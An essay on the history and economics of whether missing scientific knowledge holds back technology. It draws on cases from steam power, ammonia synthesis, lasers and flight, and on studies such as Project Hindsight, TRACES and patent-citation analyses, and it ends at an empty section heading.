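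Many of the campaigners for the National Cancer Act of 1971 expected a cure within five to ten years. Norman Sharpless, a later director of the National Cancer Institute, thinks the success of antibiotics against infections encouraged them, and he calls the act both naïve and visionary. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Right Track* (1980), people were by then asking whether science was the wrong way to attack diseases like cancer. In *The 20th anniversary of the National Cancer Act of 1971*, Kennedy (1991), who had helped to introduce the original bill, told a Senate committee that the war on cancer was "far from won".

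The death rates support him and the other sceptics, who doubted that a cure would come quickly. Adjusted for population ageing, the US death rate from cancer rose from about 199 per 100,000 people in 1971 to about 215 in 1991, then fell by roughly a third by the early 2020s. A large part of that fall came from people giving up smoking, which owes little to molecular biology, and some came from earlier detection.

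They were less clearly right that the effort was premature. Doctors made large gains against some cancers without understanding them. In the 1960s, most children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia died of it. Today around nine in ten survive, mainly because doctors ran repeated trials to find better combinations and doses of drugs, many of them available by the early 1970s. In the late 1970s, cisplatin made advanced testicular cancer curable in most patients. Barnett Rosenberg had discovered this platinum compound's effect on cells by accident while studying bacteria in an electric field.

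The money also paid for some of the missing biology. Supporters of the campaign had hoped to find viruses that cause most human cancers. Most human cancers turned out not to be caused by viruses, but research on tumour viruses in animals led Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus to show in 1976 that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus was an altered copy of a normal gene in healthy cells. Researchers identified human cancer genes within a few years. Drugs based on such knowledge took longer. Researchers noticed an abnormal chromosome in chronic myeloid leukaemia in 1960 and found in the 1980s that it produces an overactive protein. Imatinib, which blocks the protein, became generally available in 2001 and turned a fatal disease into one that most patients live with for many years.

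The objection and the reply were therefore both partly correct, because "cancer" covers hundreds of diseases and what was missing differed from one to another. People raised the objection again when the US government announced a "Cancer Moonshot" in 2016, although scientists had by then filled the gaps in knowledge that first prompted it. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* quotes Craig Thompson, then head of that cancer centre, as saying that NASA had all the physics it needed for Apollo, whereas cancer researchers still lack some of the basic science. Fred Hutch's *Nixon's War on Cancer* (2016) reports that the president of the Seattle research centre was more optimistic in 2015, calling it plausible that most if not all human cancers would have curative therapies within ten years. Those ten years have passed, and most cancers that have spread widely are still incurable.

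### Problems with this kind of evidence

People choose historical cases because they already know the outcomes. Radio makes a good story because Hertz found the waves. Room-temperature superconductivity has also seen serious effort and little success, but nobody knows whether a discovery will ever lead to success. A fair sample would also include discoveries that led to no important device, and technologies that stalled for years and then advanced without any new science. A list of successes alone cannot show how often a missing discovery delays technology.

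Hindsight also affects the choice of dates. A historian can make progress after a discovery look rapid by counting the years until the first crude device, or slow by counting the years until wide use.

| Discovery | Early device or treatment | Years | Established use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current moves a needle, 1820 | Göttingen telegraph, 1833 | 13 | Washington–Baltimore line, 1844 | 24 |
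| Electromagnetic induction, 1831 | Pixii's generator, 1832 | 1 | Edison's power station in New York, 1882 | 51 |
| Radio waves, 1888 | Marconi's first transmissions, 1895 | 7 | Regular transatlantic service, 1907 | 19 |
| Diphtheria bacterium grown, 1884 | Antitoxin, 1890 | 6 | Routine hospital treatment, 1894 | 10 |
| Nuclear fission, 1938 | Chicago reactor, 1942 | 4 | Calder Hall power station, 1956 | 18 |

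For the generator, the gap between discovery and use is one year or fifty-one, depending on the end date. The shorter gap is the time it took to exploit the phenomenon at all, and the longer one also includes the time it took to develop the know-how and demand that a business needs.

Most of these discoveries also depended on earlier devices, as von Klitzing's did on the transistor. Oersted needed a steady current, which nobody could produce before Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1800. Hertz made his waves with an induction coil, which instrument makers had been improving for decades. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria in the 1670s, but to connect them to diseases, Koch needed better lenses, dyes that made them visible in tissue, and methods for growing one kind at a time. Better instrument making could have led to both the discoveries and the technologies sooner.

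Finally, both a stall and the progress that follows it can have several causes. Ronalds had a kind of telegraph in 1816 but no customer. The atomic bomb came quickly after the discovery of fission partly because a world war broke out nine months after that discovery. In July 1939 the US Navy told Szilard that there was almost no way it could pay for his research, and without the war the reactor might have taken much longer.

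Even the four-year delay in discovering fission has no agreed explanation. Pearson attributes it mainly to physicists' belief that nuclei could not break in two. Sime (2015), in *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission*, replies that the chemists also misled the physicists. The chemists wrongly expected elements beyond uranium to behave like transition metals, so for four years they were sure that fragments of uranium were new heavy elements. Pearson also warns that it is easy to argue in hindsight that most discoveries could have come sooner, and that a four-year delay may not be unusual. Segrè later admitted that he could not say whether Fermi's group would have understood the pulses if they had left off the foil and seen them.

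## Cases where technology came first, or waited for something else

Radio and nuclear reactors came soon after the discoveries they depended on, but many technologies did not. People used some of them for decades before anyone could explain why they worked. For others, physicists published the necessary science a generation before anyone built the device. Both patterns count against the claim that a lack of discoveries limits technological progress.

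### The steam engine

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, installed an engine near Dudley Castle to pump water out of a coal mine. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The cylinder was about 21 inches across, so with a perfect vacuum the air would have pressed on the piston with more than two tonnes of force.

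Newcomen had no theory of how heat becomes work. Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, published the first one in 1824, and by then engineers had made the best steam engines more than ten times as efficient as Newcomen's. They measured efficiency as "duty", the pounds of water an engine could raise one foot per bushel of coal. The figures below are approximate, partly because the weight of a bushel varied, and the last two come from the best trials rather than everyday running.

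| Date | Engine | Duty (millions) | Share of the coal's heat turned into work |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1720 | Newcomen | 5 | 0.5% |
| 1770s | Smeaton | 9–10 | 1% |
| 1780s–1790s | Watt | 20–27 | 2–3% |
| 1816 | Woolf | 57 | 6% |
| 1835 | Cornish engine, Fowey Consols mine | 125 | 13% |

John Smeaton doubled the duty of Newcomen's design by building a small test engine and varying one thing at a time. James Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot. Arthur Woolf used steam at higher pressure and let it expand through two cylinders in turn. From 1811, mine owners in Cornwall published the duty of their engines every month, so engineers could see which designs did best and copy them.

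Carnot's theory grew out of this practical work. Nuvolari (2026) recounts in *Innovation as economic history* that it followed a debate over whether high-pressure or low-pressure engines performed better. Carnot argued that the maximum work obtainable from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures the engine runs between. In modern terms, the largest share of the heat that can become work is 1 − Tc/Th, where Tc and Th are the temperatures of the condenser and the boiler in kelvin. With a condenser at 40 °C, the limit is 16 percent for steam at 100 °C and 26 percent for steam at 150 °C, so high-pressure steam has an advantage because it is hotter. Hardly any engineers read Carnot before the 1840s, and the Cornish engineers reached the 1835 figure without his theory.

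Early steam power therefore did not depend on thermodynamics. The case that it depended on seventeenth-century science is stronger. Evangelista Torricelli showed in 1643 that air exerts pressure, Otto von Guericke built a vacuum pump soon afterwards, and Denis Papin made a small model of a piston driven by condensing steam around 1690. In *Science, Technology, and Knowledge* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that nobody would have built such an engine without knowing that a vacuum is possible and that an atmosphere surrounds the earth. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Joel Mokyr's economy of ideas*, most historians of science disagree with him and credit the engine to tinkering.

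Mokyr has the better argument for atmospheric engines like Newcomen's. Nobody knows how much Newcomen had read, but a person who did not know that air exerts pressure would have had no reason to condense steam under a piston. The argument is weaker for steam power in general, because high-pressure steam can push a piston without help from the atmosphere, and anyone who had seen steam lift a pot lid could have thought of that. However, metalworkers around 1700 couldn't make boilers and cylinders that held high pressure safely, and practical high-pressure engines appeared only around 1800. Knowing about atmospheric pressure let engineers build a working engine before metalworkers had those skills. Even so, 69 years passed between Torricelli's experiment and Newcomen's engine.

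### Vaccination and the ammonia catalyst

In 1796 Edward Jenner, a country doctor in Gloucestershire, took matter from a cowpox sore on a milkmaid's hand and scratched it into the arm of an eight-year-old boy. Six weeks later he did the same with matter from a smallpox sore, and the boy stayed well. Dairy workers already believed that cowpox protected them. Before this, doctors had protected patients by deliberately infecting them with smallpox itself, which usually caused a mild case but killed perhaps one or two in a hundred.

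Vaccination had already saved an enormous number of lives by the time scientists identified antibodies, around 1890, and viruses, later that decade. But without that knowledge, doctors could not extend Jenner's method. It worked because cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, happens to protect people against smallpox, and doctors had no way to find or make an equivalent for other diseases. The next vaccines came more than eighty years later, when Louis Pasteur, who attributed diseases to particular microbes, learned to weaken the ones that cause chicken cholera and anthrax. Jenner was also wrong that one vaccination protects for life, as doctors learned when vaccinated people caught smallpox in later epidemics.

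The German company BASF had much more theory to guide it when it looked for a way to make ammonia, the starting point for nitrogen fertilizer. Air is mostly nitrogen, but the two atoms in a nitrogen molecule hold together so strongly that it rarely reacts. Chemists wanted to combine it with hydrogen:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

When nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, four molecules of gas become two, so high pressure favours ammonia. The reaction gives off heat, so a low temperature favours it too, but cool gases react too slowly to be useful. Fritz Haber and others measured the balance between ammonia and the gases that form it. At 500 °C, ammonia can make up only about 0.1 percent of the mixture at ordinary pressure but about 18 percent at 200 atmospheres. In 1909 Haber demonstrated the process with osmium as the catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, but the world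 had only about a hundred kilograms of osmium.

Chemists could calculate that nitrogen and hydrogen would combine to form ammonia and what pressure the reaction needed, but no theory predicted which solids would speed it up. Alwin Mittasch and his colleagues at BASF therefore tried one after another, a couple of grams at a time, in small reactors. By most accounts, they had run some 6,500 tests on about 2,500 substances by 1912, and accounts that include work into the 1920s give a total of about 20,000 tests. The most important result came in November 1909, when a sample of Swedish iron ore worked unusually well and the team found that its impurities were responsible. BASF opened its first plant in 1913, using iron with small amounts of other compounds, such as aluminium oxide. Gerhard Ertl did not work out in detail how the iron surface splits nitrogen until the 1970s and 1980s.

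BASF lacked intermediate knowledge about catalysts and got what it needed by brute-force testing. This worked because each test was cheap and quick and gave a clear result. Leo Szilard's plan to test all 92 elements was the same kind of search.

### The laser

Albert Einstein described stimulated emission in 1917, and Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960. Through stimulated emission, an excited atom can add to the light passing it, but an atom in the lower state absorbs that light just as readily. A material therefore amplifies light only if it has more atoms in the upper state than in the lower one. Heating can't achieve this, because at temperature T the ratio of upper-state to lower-state atoms is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy gap between the states and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, the ratio is about 10⁻³⁰ for the red light of Maiman's laser and about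 0.996 for the microwaves that Charles Townes worked with.

Townes therefore had the easier problem. In 1951 he realized that he could use an electric field to separate excited ammonia molecules from the rest and send them into a metal cavity, where their radiation would bounce back and forth and build up. His device, the maser, worked in 1954. In 1958 he and Arthur Schawlow explained how to do the same with visible light and a pair of mirrors. Several groups raced to build such a device, and Maiman did it first, in under two years.

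Theodore Maiman built the first laser with existing materials. Manufacturers had been making synthetic rubies since the early 1900s, and he lit his with a photographer's flash lamp. But he needed one piece of intermediate knowledge, which was how much of the light ruby absorbs it turns into red light. Other physicists had dismissed ruby because a published measurement implied that the figure was only about 1 percent. Maiman measured it again and got about 75 percent.

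For most of the 43 years, the missing piece was an idea. Physicists understood how atoms emit light but rarely thought about amplifiers. Radio engineers knew how to turn an amplifier into a source of steady waves by feeding its output back into it, but few of them knew quantum theory. Radar work during the Second World War brought the two groups together and left them with plenty of microwave equipment. The Soviet physicist Valentin Fabrikant had suggested a way to amplify light around 1940, but almost nobody followed it up. Townes thought the laser could have come decades earlier.

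Demand for the laser was also weak. Hardly anyone was trying to build one before the 1950s, and after 1960 people joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. Doubling the number of engineers in 1930 would probably not have produced the laser much sooner, because they would have been working on something else. A few more people who knew both quantum theory and radio might have made a large difference.

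### Powered flight

By 1810 George Cayley, an English landowner, had worked out that a flying machine should have fixed wings for lift and a separate engine for thrust. He knew that the engines of his day were too heavy. The power needed for level flight is

P = Wv / (L/D),

where W is the aircraft's weight, v is its airspeed and L/D is the ratio of lift to drag. The aircraft that Wilbur and Orville Wright flew in 1903 weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot. At 13 metres per second, with lift about six times the drag, it needed roughly 7 kilowatts, or 10 horsepower. Their engine produced about 12, and the propellers wasted around a quarter of that, so they had just about enough.

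Engine weight was an obstacle to powered flight for most of the nineteenth century, but by the end it was no longer the main one. In 1894 Hiram Maxim's steam-powered machine, which weighed over three tonnes, briefly lifted off its test track. In 1903 Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had a petrol engine about as heavy as the Wrights' and more than four times as powerful, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac River twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. He had spent around $70,000, while the Wrights put their costs at under $1,000.

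The Wrights began with control. Wilbur thought that a pilot should balance an aircraft as a cyclist balances a bicycle, and in 1899 he devised a way to do this by twisting the wings. They were also short of intermediate knowledge. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from the standard formula,

L = kSv²C,

where S is the area of the wing, C depends on its shape and angle, and k is a constant for the pressure of moving air. The accepted value of k, 0.005 in pounds, feet and miles per hour, came from Smeaton, the engine builder, who had published it in 1759. The correct value is about 0.0033, so designers who used Smeaton's figure expected 50 percent too much lift. To get better values of C, the Wrights built a wooden wind tunnel six feet long in the autumn of 1901 and tested up to 200 small wings in about two months. They gave their next glider longer,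 narrower wings, and it flew well.

The Wright brothers worked without a sound theory of lift, which Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski were only beginning to develop. Their 1901 wind tunnel measurements could have been made earlier, since Francis Wenham had built a wind tunnel in England thirty years before. The brothers collected the missing data in one autumn, whereas engineers took decades to learn how to build light engines.

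### Mokyr's argument

Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, has an account that covers these cases as well as fission and germ theory. He divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Propositional knowledge is about nature, and includes craft experience and folk observation as well as science. Prescriptive knowledge consists of techniques, or instructions for doing something. Laws, phenomena and intermediate knowledge are propositional, and much know-how is prescriptive. Mokyr calls the propositional knowledge that supports a technique its epistemic base.

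People can invent a technique with very little understanding of why it works, and in the extreme case they know only that it does. Mokyr, in *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology*, describes the world before 1750 as one of "engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy, farming without soil science". Other techniques require more understanding before anyone can invent them, and he finds it hard to imagine people discovering nuclear resonance imaging by trial and error.

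A wider base of knowledge makes invention faster, because researchers waste less time on things that can't work, such as turning lead into gold by chemistry. It also makes inventions easier to improve, because someone who knows why a device works can tell which parts to change. If the base stays the same, each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, and eventually improvement may stop. In 1856, for example, Henry Bessemer announced that he could make steel cheaply by blowing air through molten iron to burn off the carbon. Manufacturers who bought licences got brittle metal, because their ore contained phosphorus and the iron in his trials contained very little. Two cousins, Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and Percy Gilchrist, solved the problem in the late 1870s by reasoning from chemistry that a furnace lining containing lime would absorb the phosphorus.

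Mokyr also holds that having the knowledge behind a technique does not guarantee that anyone will invent it. His 2016 paper suggests that the Greeks and Romans may have known enough to make eyeglasses, yet they never did. The Nobel Prize's popular account of his work, *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), adds that ideas also need practical and commercial knowledge, and that Britain industrialized first because it had many artisans and engineers who could turn designs into products.

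### How the cure for scurvy was lost

A technique can also be lost when people know little about why it works. Scurvy made sailors' gums bleed and their old wounds reopen, and it killed many on long voyages. Vasco da Gama's crew learned in the 1490s that citrus fruit cured it, but later crews repeatedly forgot and rediscovered this. In 1747 James Lind, a Scottish naval surgeon, divided twelve sick sailors into pairs and gave each pair a different remedy, such as cider, vinegar, sea water, or oranges and lemons. The two who ate the fruit recovered within about a week.

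Lind did not understand why citrus cured scurvy. *Solving scurvy through deus ex machina* recounts that he proposed preserving lemon juice by slowly evaporating it into a syrup. The heat destroyed most of the vitamin C, which nobody knew existed. The Royal Navy nevertheless began issuing ordinary lemon juice in 1795, and scurvy almost vanished from the fleet.

People knew that lemon juice prevented scurvy but not why, and many doctors credited the acid. In the 1860s the British navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to limes from British colonies in the Caribbean. Lime juice is just as acidic but contains much less vitamin C, and months of storage destroyed much of that. For years nobody noticed, because steamships had shortened voyages and sailors ate enough fresh food to stay healthy. Then members of some polar expeditions, who went without fresh food for months, developed scurvy despite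 drinking lime juice. Doctors began to doubt the old cure, and many came to blame bacteria in badly preserved meat. Mises Wire's *Scientific Regress* quotes the writer Maciej Cegłowski's remark that scientists at the start of the twentieth century knew less about scurvy than an average sea captain in Napoleonic times.

The success of germ theory made this mistake easier, since bacteria did cause many other diseases. The correction began by chance in 1907, when two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, gave guinea pigs scurvy by feeding them grain. Most animals make their own vitamin C, but guinea pigs, like people, can't, so researchers could now test foods quickly. In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues in London showed that lime juice was much weaker than lemon juice. Chemists identified the vitamin around 1930 and soon learned to make it. People could then measure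 how much vitamin C a juice contained, so a change of fruit could no longer ruin the cure without anyone noticing.

### How well the argument fits

Scurvy and vaccination fit Mokyr's argument well, but the steam engine is a harder case. Its efficiency rose more than tenfold in the century before Carnot and roughly doubled again by 1835, with little sign that engineers were running out of improvements for lack of theory. Mokyr could reply that the engineers' knowledge base was growing throughout, because Smeaton's measurements and the monthly Cornish reports count as propositional knowledge. That reply is fair, but nobody has an independent measure of how wide a base is, so a historian can always call it wide when improvement continued and narrow when it stopped.

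Theory made a clearer difference to new kinds of engine. In 1859 the Scottish engineer William Rankine wrote that people normally improve machines by changing details of earlier ones, but that people who know the laws behind a machine can work out how to make it as efficient as possible and adapt it to any circumstances. Rudolf Diesel did something like this when he designed an engine from Carnot's principles. In 1897 the engine turned about 26 percent of the heat in its fuel into work, twice as much as in the best trial of a Cornish engine.

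The ammonia catalyst fits Mokyr's argument less well. Chemists understand surfaces far better than they did in 1913, yet most ammonia plants still use an iron catalyst much like Mittasch's. His catalyst may be close to the best possible, in which case more understanding could not have improved it much. Mokyr allows for this, since he thinks that adding to the knowledge behind a technique brings diminishing returns after a certain point. He also says that trying every possibility is slower, less certain and far more expensive than knowing what to look for. The search at BASF was expensive, but the team found a promising kind of catalyst within a year. Mokyr notes in a VoxEU column that modern tools let scientists search through far more possibilities much faster.

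The laser and the aeroplane support Mokyr's point that knowledge alone is not enough. They fit less well with his claim that past societies could provide so little material comfort chiefly because of things people could have known but didn't. That may be true of medicine before 1850, but the basic physics of the laser had been in print for decades, and anyone with a fan and a wooden box could have gathered the data the Wrights lacked. Mokyr's modern example is also doubtful. He says we have not tamed fusion because we don't know enough high-energy physics, but we mainly lack intermediate knowledge and know-how.

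### Instruments as a cause of discovery

Oersted could not have made his discovery without a battery, and Mokyr thinks this kind of dependence is common. His Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (Mokyr, 2025), describes a loop in which science leads to new techniques, which then lead to new science. Torricelli's and Guericke's work on air and vacuum led to the steam engine, and the engine led to thermodynamics. In the VoxEU column, he borrows the historian Derek Price's term "artificial revelation" for what people can see only through instruments.

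Microscopes are one of Mokyr's main examples. A simple glass lens bends each colour by a different amount, so early microscopes gave blurred images with coloured fringes. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister, a wine merchant and the father of the surgeon Joseph Lister, published a way to combine lenses so that their errors largely cancelled. Mokyr credits this with making bacteria clear enough to study, and so opening the way to germ theory. Better lenses were not enough by themselves, because Robert Koch's work on anthrax came 46 years later. The chemical industry also contributed many of the dyes Koch used, which it had developed to colour cloth.

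X-ray crystallography is a stronger example, because an ordinary microscope could not have replaced it. The spacing between atoms in a crystal is thousands of times smaller than the wavelength of visible light, but similar to the wavelength of X-rays. Layers of atoms a distance d apart reflect X-rays of wavelength λ strongly only at angles θ that satisfy nλ = 2d sin θ, where n is a whole number. William Henry Bragg and his son Lawrence could therefore calculate the spacing by measuring the angles. Mokyr says that the technique has led to more than twenty Nobel Prizes, and Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images of DNA helped to reveal its structure in 1953. Even a brilliant biologist in 1900 could not have found that structure by reasoning alone. Finding it sooner would have required earlier development of the X-ray tube, crystallographic methods and ways to prepare pure DNA, and much of that work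 was engineering.

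## How much inventions draw on basic research

Historical cases can't show how often a missing discovery holds a technology back, so since the 1960s researchers have tried to answer the question by counting how often inventions draw on basic research. Most of them define basic research as work done to understand nature, so their counts include phenomena and intermediate knowledge as well as fundamental laws.

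### Two counts from the 1960s

Between 1945 and 1963 the American armed services spent about $10 billion on research in science and technology, and the Department of Defense wanted to know what that research had produced. In Project Hindsight, teams of military and civilian specialists examined twenty recent military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft, a howitzer and a navigation satellite. Where they could, they compared each one with an older system that did the same job. If the new system used something the old one had not, they asked its engineers where the idea had come from, then asked whoever the engineers named, and so on until they reached the originator. They defined an "event" as a short piece of work that began with a new idea and ended with the first demonstration that it was feasible.

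The teams documented 710 events and classified 91 percent as technology and 9 percent as science. Only 0.3 percent, or about two events, were undirected science, meaning research not aimed at solving an assigned problem.

The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of undirected research, published a study that suggested the opposite, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). Investigators in Chicago traced the history of five innovations: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in computer memories) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping unstable molecules in a frozen gas so that chemists can study them). About 70 percent of the key events in these histories were non-mission research, which had no practical aim, 20 percent were mission-oriented research and 10 percent were development.

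The Hindsight teams considered only work since the Second World War, so they could go back about twenty years at most, while the TRACES investigators went back as far as the 1850s. In TRACES, about 70 percent of the non-mission events behind an innovation had already happened twenty years before it, compared with only 38 percent of the mission-oriented events. If 100 events were split in the TRACES proportions, 70 would be non-mission, 20 mission-oriented and 10 development. Removing everything more than twenty years old would leave 21 non-mission events, about 12 mission-oriented ones and, if all the development was recent, 10 development events. The cutoff would reduce the non-mission share from 70 percent to just under half.

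The shorter window therefore explains only part of the gap between 70 percent and 0.3 percent. Much of the rest comes from what counted as an event. The Hindsight teams recorded only differences between a weapon and its predecessor, so they left out knowledge that both generations used, however much the weapons depended on it. They also did not call research undirected if it clearly belonged to a larger programme run by an agency with a practical mission, so a physicist who discovered a new effect while working on such a programme could count as doing directed research. The choice of technologies mattered too, since an improved missile builds on a working one, whereas the video recorder and the pill were largely new.

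Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed Hindsight, acknowledged many of its limits in the final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969). He estimated that a more exhaustive search would have found two or three times as many events. He warned readers not to draw conclusions about the value of the whole stock of knowledge, and he doubted that people who knew no wave mechanics could have invented the transistor. He also suggested that undirected research contributes to technology largely through what engineers learn as undergraduates, such as Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations. People interviewed about a missile are unlikely to name such basic knowledge as the source of an idea.

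TRACES has the opposite weakness. Almost every device builds on some earlier work in physics or chemistry, so investigators who can look back as far as they like will eventually reach pure science. TRACES also stopped counting when an innovation appeared, which left out the later work that made it cheap and reliable. Both studies gave every event equal weight, although the transistor mattered far more than most of the others.

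Hindsight also found that officials had started work on at least three of the systems, including the Lance missile, after receiving mistaken assurances that the necessary science and technology already existed. About 41 percent of the events for Lance, and 60 percent of those for the second Minuteman, came after development had begun. Engineers often discovered what they didn't know only by trying to build something, which is hard to reconcile with the linear model. But these were mostly gaps in know-how and intermediate knowledge, which the engineers could fill during the project.

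### Heart surgery

Physiologist Julius Comroe and anaesthetist Robert Dripps tried to make such tracing more systematic in "Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science" (1976). They asked doctors to choose the ten most important clinical advances in heart and lung medicine over the previous thirty years, which included open-heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and intensive care. They and about 140 consultants identified 137 bodies of knowledge that the advances had required. They then reviewed about 4,000 papers and picked 529 as key. Of these, 41 percent reported work with no clinical aim at the time, and about 62 percent reported basic research.

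Open-heart surgery shows how an invention can depend on a body of knowledge. Surgeons had ether from 1846, but John Gibbon did not complete the first successful operation with a heart–lung machine until 1953. In the meantime, doctors had to learn about blood groups to give transfusions safely. They needed heparin to stop blood from clotting in the machine, and something to reverse its effect afterwards. They also needed ways to diagnose a defect before opening the chest, and a pump that did not destroy blood cells. Several of these advances were discoveries and others were engineering, and routine surgery required all of them.

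The figure of 62 percent depends on an unusually broad definition. Comroe and Dripps called research basic if the investigator tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, even if he was studying patients and hoped to treat them. This is why the share of basic research was so much larger than the share with no clinical aim. They also relied heavily on their own judgement to choose the key papers. Jonathan Grant and colleagues re-examined the study in 2003 and concluded that it was neither repeatable nor reliable. Using citations instead, they estimated that only 2 to 21 percent of the research behind advances in intensive care for newborn babies was basic.

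### Asking firms what they could have done without

The economist Edwin Mansfield asked, more usefully, what would have happened without the research. For "Academic Research and Industrial Innovation" (1991), he surveyed 76 large American firms in seven industries about the products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985. Executives estimated what share of these would have been delayed by at least a year, or never developed, without academic research from the previous fifteen years.

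| Industry | Products that needed recent academic research | Processes that needed it |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 27% | 29% |
| Instruments | 16% | 2% |
| Metals | 13% | 12% |
| Information processing | 11% | 11% |
| Electrical equipment | 6% | 3% |
| Chemicals | 4% | 2% |
| Oil | 1% | 1% |
| Average | 11% | 9% |

Firms had developed another 8 percent of products and 6 percent of processes with very substantial help from recent academic research, though they could have done so without it. On average, about seven years passed between the research and the product. When Mansfield repeated the survey for 1986 to 1994, the averages rose to 15 percent of products and 11 percent of processes.

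Executives were guessing, and they may not have known where their engineers' ideas came from. They could easily overlook research that reached them inside a purchased machine or through a newly hired graduate. The question also excluded older science and companies' own basic research, so Bell Laboratories' work on the transistor would not have counted. The figures therefore probably understate how much industry relied on science. On the other hand, one year is a short delay, and the executives estimated that nearly nine in ten products would have avoided a delay that long. Drugs are the exception, and knowledge of particular molecules and organisms matters most in that industry.

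Of the older measures, Mansfield's comes closest to testing whether research is a binding constraint. But he asked what firms would have lost without fifteen years of academic research, and someone deciding whether to pay for more research needs to know how much the additional research would add.

### Counting the steps from a patent to a paper

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used citations instead of interviews in "The Dual Frontier" (2017). A patent lists earlier patents and publications that bear on the invention. Ahmadpoor and Jones took 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research papers, and measured the shortest chain of citations between each patent and any paper. As Clancy explains in *How useful is science*, a patent that cites a paper directly is at distance one. A patent that cites no paper, but cites a patent at distance one, is at distance two, and so on.

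For example, a physicist might publish a paper on a crystal that gives off blue light. If a company patents a lamp component and cites the paper, its patent is at distance one. A patent for a bicycle lamp that cites the component patent is at distance two. A patent for a bracket that fixes the lamp to the handlebars, and cites only the lamp patent, is at distance three. If the bracket patent also cited a paper on metal fatigue, it would be at distance one, because only the shortest chain of citations counts.

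Ahmadpoor and Jones found that 61 percent of patents connect back to at least one paper, and 80 percent of papers cited by other papers connect forward to at least one patent. Linked patents and papers are typically two to four steps from the nearest document of the other kind.

The distance between patents and scientific papers varies widely by field. Patents in molecular biology, combinatorial chemistry (making and testing large families of compounds), superconductors and artificial intelligence tend to be close to science, while patents for chairs and seats are far from it. Papers in nanotechnology and some parts of computer science are close to patents, and those in mathematics are among the furthest away. Mathematics can still be useful to inventors, but a theorem may reach them through physics, then engineering, then software, and each stage adds to the distance.

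The bracket in the example shows why a citation does not prove that an invention depended on the research. The bracket would count among the 61 percent, even though its inventor could have designed it for an oil lamp. Citations mainly define what an inventor can legally claim as new, and lawyers and patent examiners add many of them. An inventor may never have read a cited paper, or may have found it after the invention worked. Long chains of citations also form easily because millions of patents cite one another.

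Patent citations also miss some of the research that inventions draw on. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) gives the example of a 1972 patent for equipment that monitors the brain's electrical activity. The patent cites no scientific papers, not even those of Hans Berger, who founded the field in the 1920s and 1930s. Inventors rarely cite what has become common knowledge, so the most fundamental discoveries may be the least visible in patent citations.

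Patents close to science tend to be worth more. *Standing on the shoulders of science* (Krieger 2024) compares patents within the same technology and estimates that those building on science are worth 4.0 to 42.3 percent more, after allowing for differences in firms' research strategies. The premium is larger for firms with more experience of using science. This fits the idea that science makes inventions better, but firms may assign their best people to projects near the scientific frontier, and those people might have produced valuable patents anyway.

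### What happened when scientists lost access to research

To test whether science causes invention, researchers need an event that changes the supply of scientific knowledge for reasons unrelated to the inventions themselves. The First World War was such an event. Before 1914, scientists read foreign journals and met at international conferences. The war split most of them into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. Foreign journals arrived late, and organizers cancelled conferences or invited only one side. After the war, the Allies boycotted scientists from the Central countries.

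Iaria and colleagues collected papers published in 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930, along with lists of the world's university scientists. After 1914, the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent relative to citations of recent research at home. Citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall in the same way, so scientists were probably unaware of the newer results rather than refusing to cite them out of hostility.

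The researchers then compared scientists who had relied on foreign research before the war with those who had relied on domestic research. American biochemists, for example, had drawn heavily on the best work from the other camp, while American biologists had drawn more on American work. After 1914 the biochemists published about 30 percent fewer papers in the leading journals, relative to the biologists. Scientists who had relied on foreign research also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations. Losing access to the most cited 1 percent of papers did at least twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3 or 5 percent.

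A war could reduce a scientist's output in many other ways. The comparison accounts for anything that affected all scientists equally, and the result also holds after adjusting for disruption specific to a camp of countries or a scientific field. It holds without the chemists, many of whom were developing poison gas. The researchers checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign work had not died at an unusual rate. The comparison is much better evidence of cause and effect than a count of citations.

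They also measured the effect on technology by searching 2.5 million later American patents for words, such as "isotope" and "magnetron", that a scientist had been the first to use in the title of a paper. Scientists who had lost access to frontier research introduced fewer new words that later appeared in patents. The measure captures influence that inventors do not cite, but it is crude. "Magnetron" appears 9,638 times in the patents and "electroencephalogram" seven times, which reflects how many people patented radar and microwave equipment more than how much each device depended on its founding paper. A shortage of new words also does not prove that any particular device arrived late.

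Ability did not protect scientists who were cut off from the best research. The output of the more productive half fell 5 to 15 times as much as that of the less productive half. Iaria and colleagues infer that talented scientists gain more from access to the best research, and so lose more without it. That may well be right, but the comparison is in absolute numbers of papers, and scientists who publish more have more papers to lose.

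### More money for science

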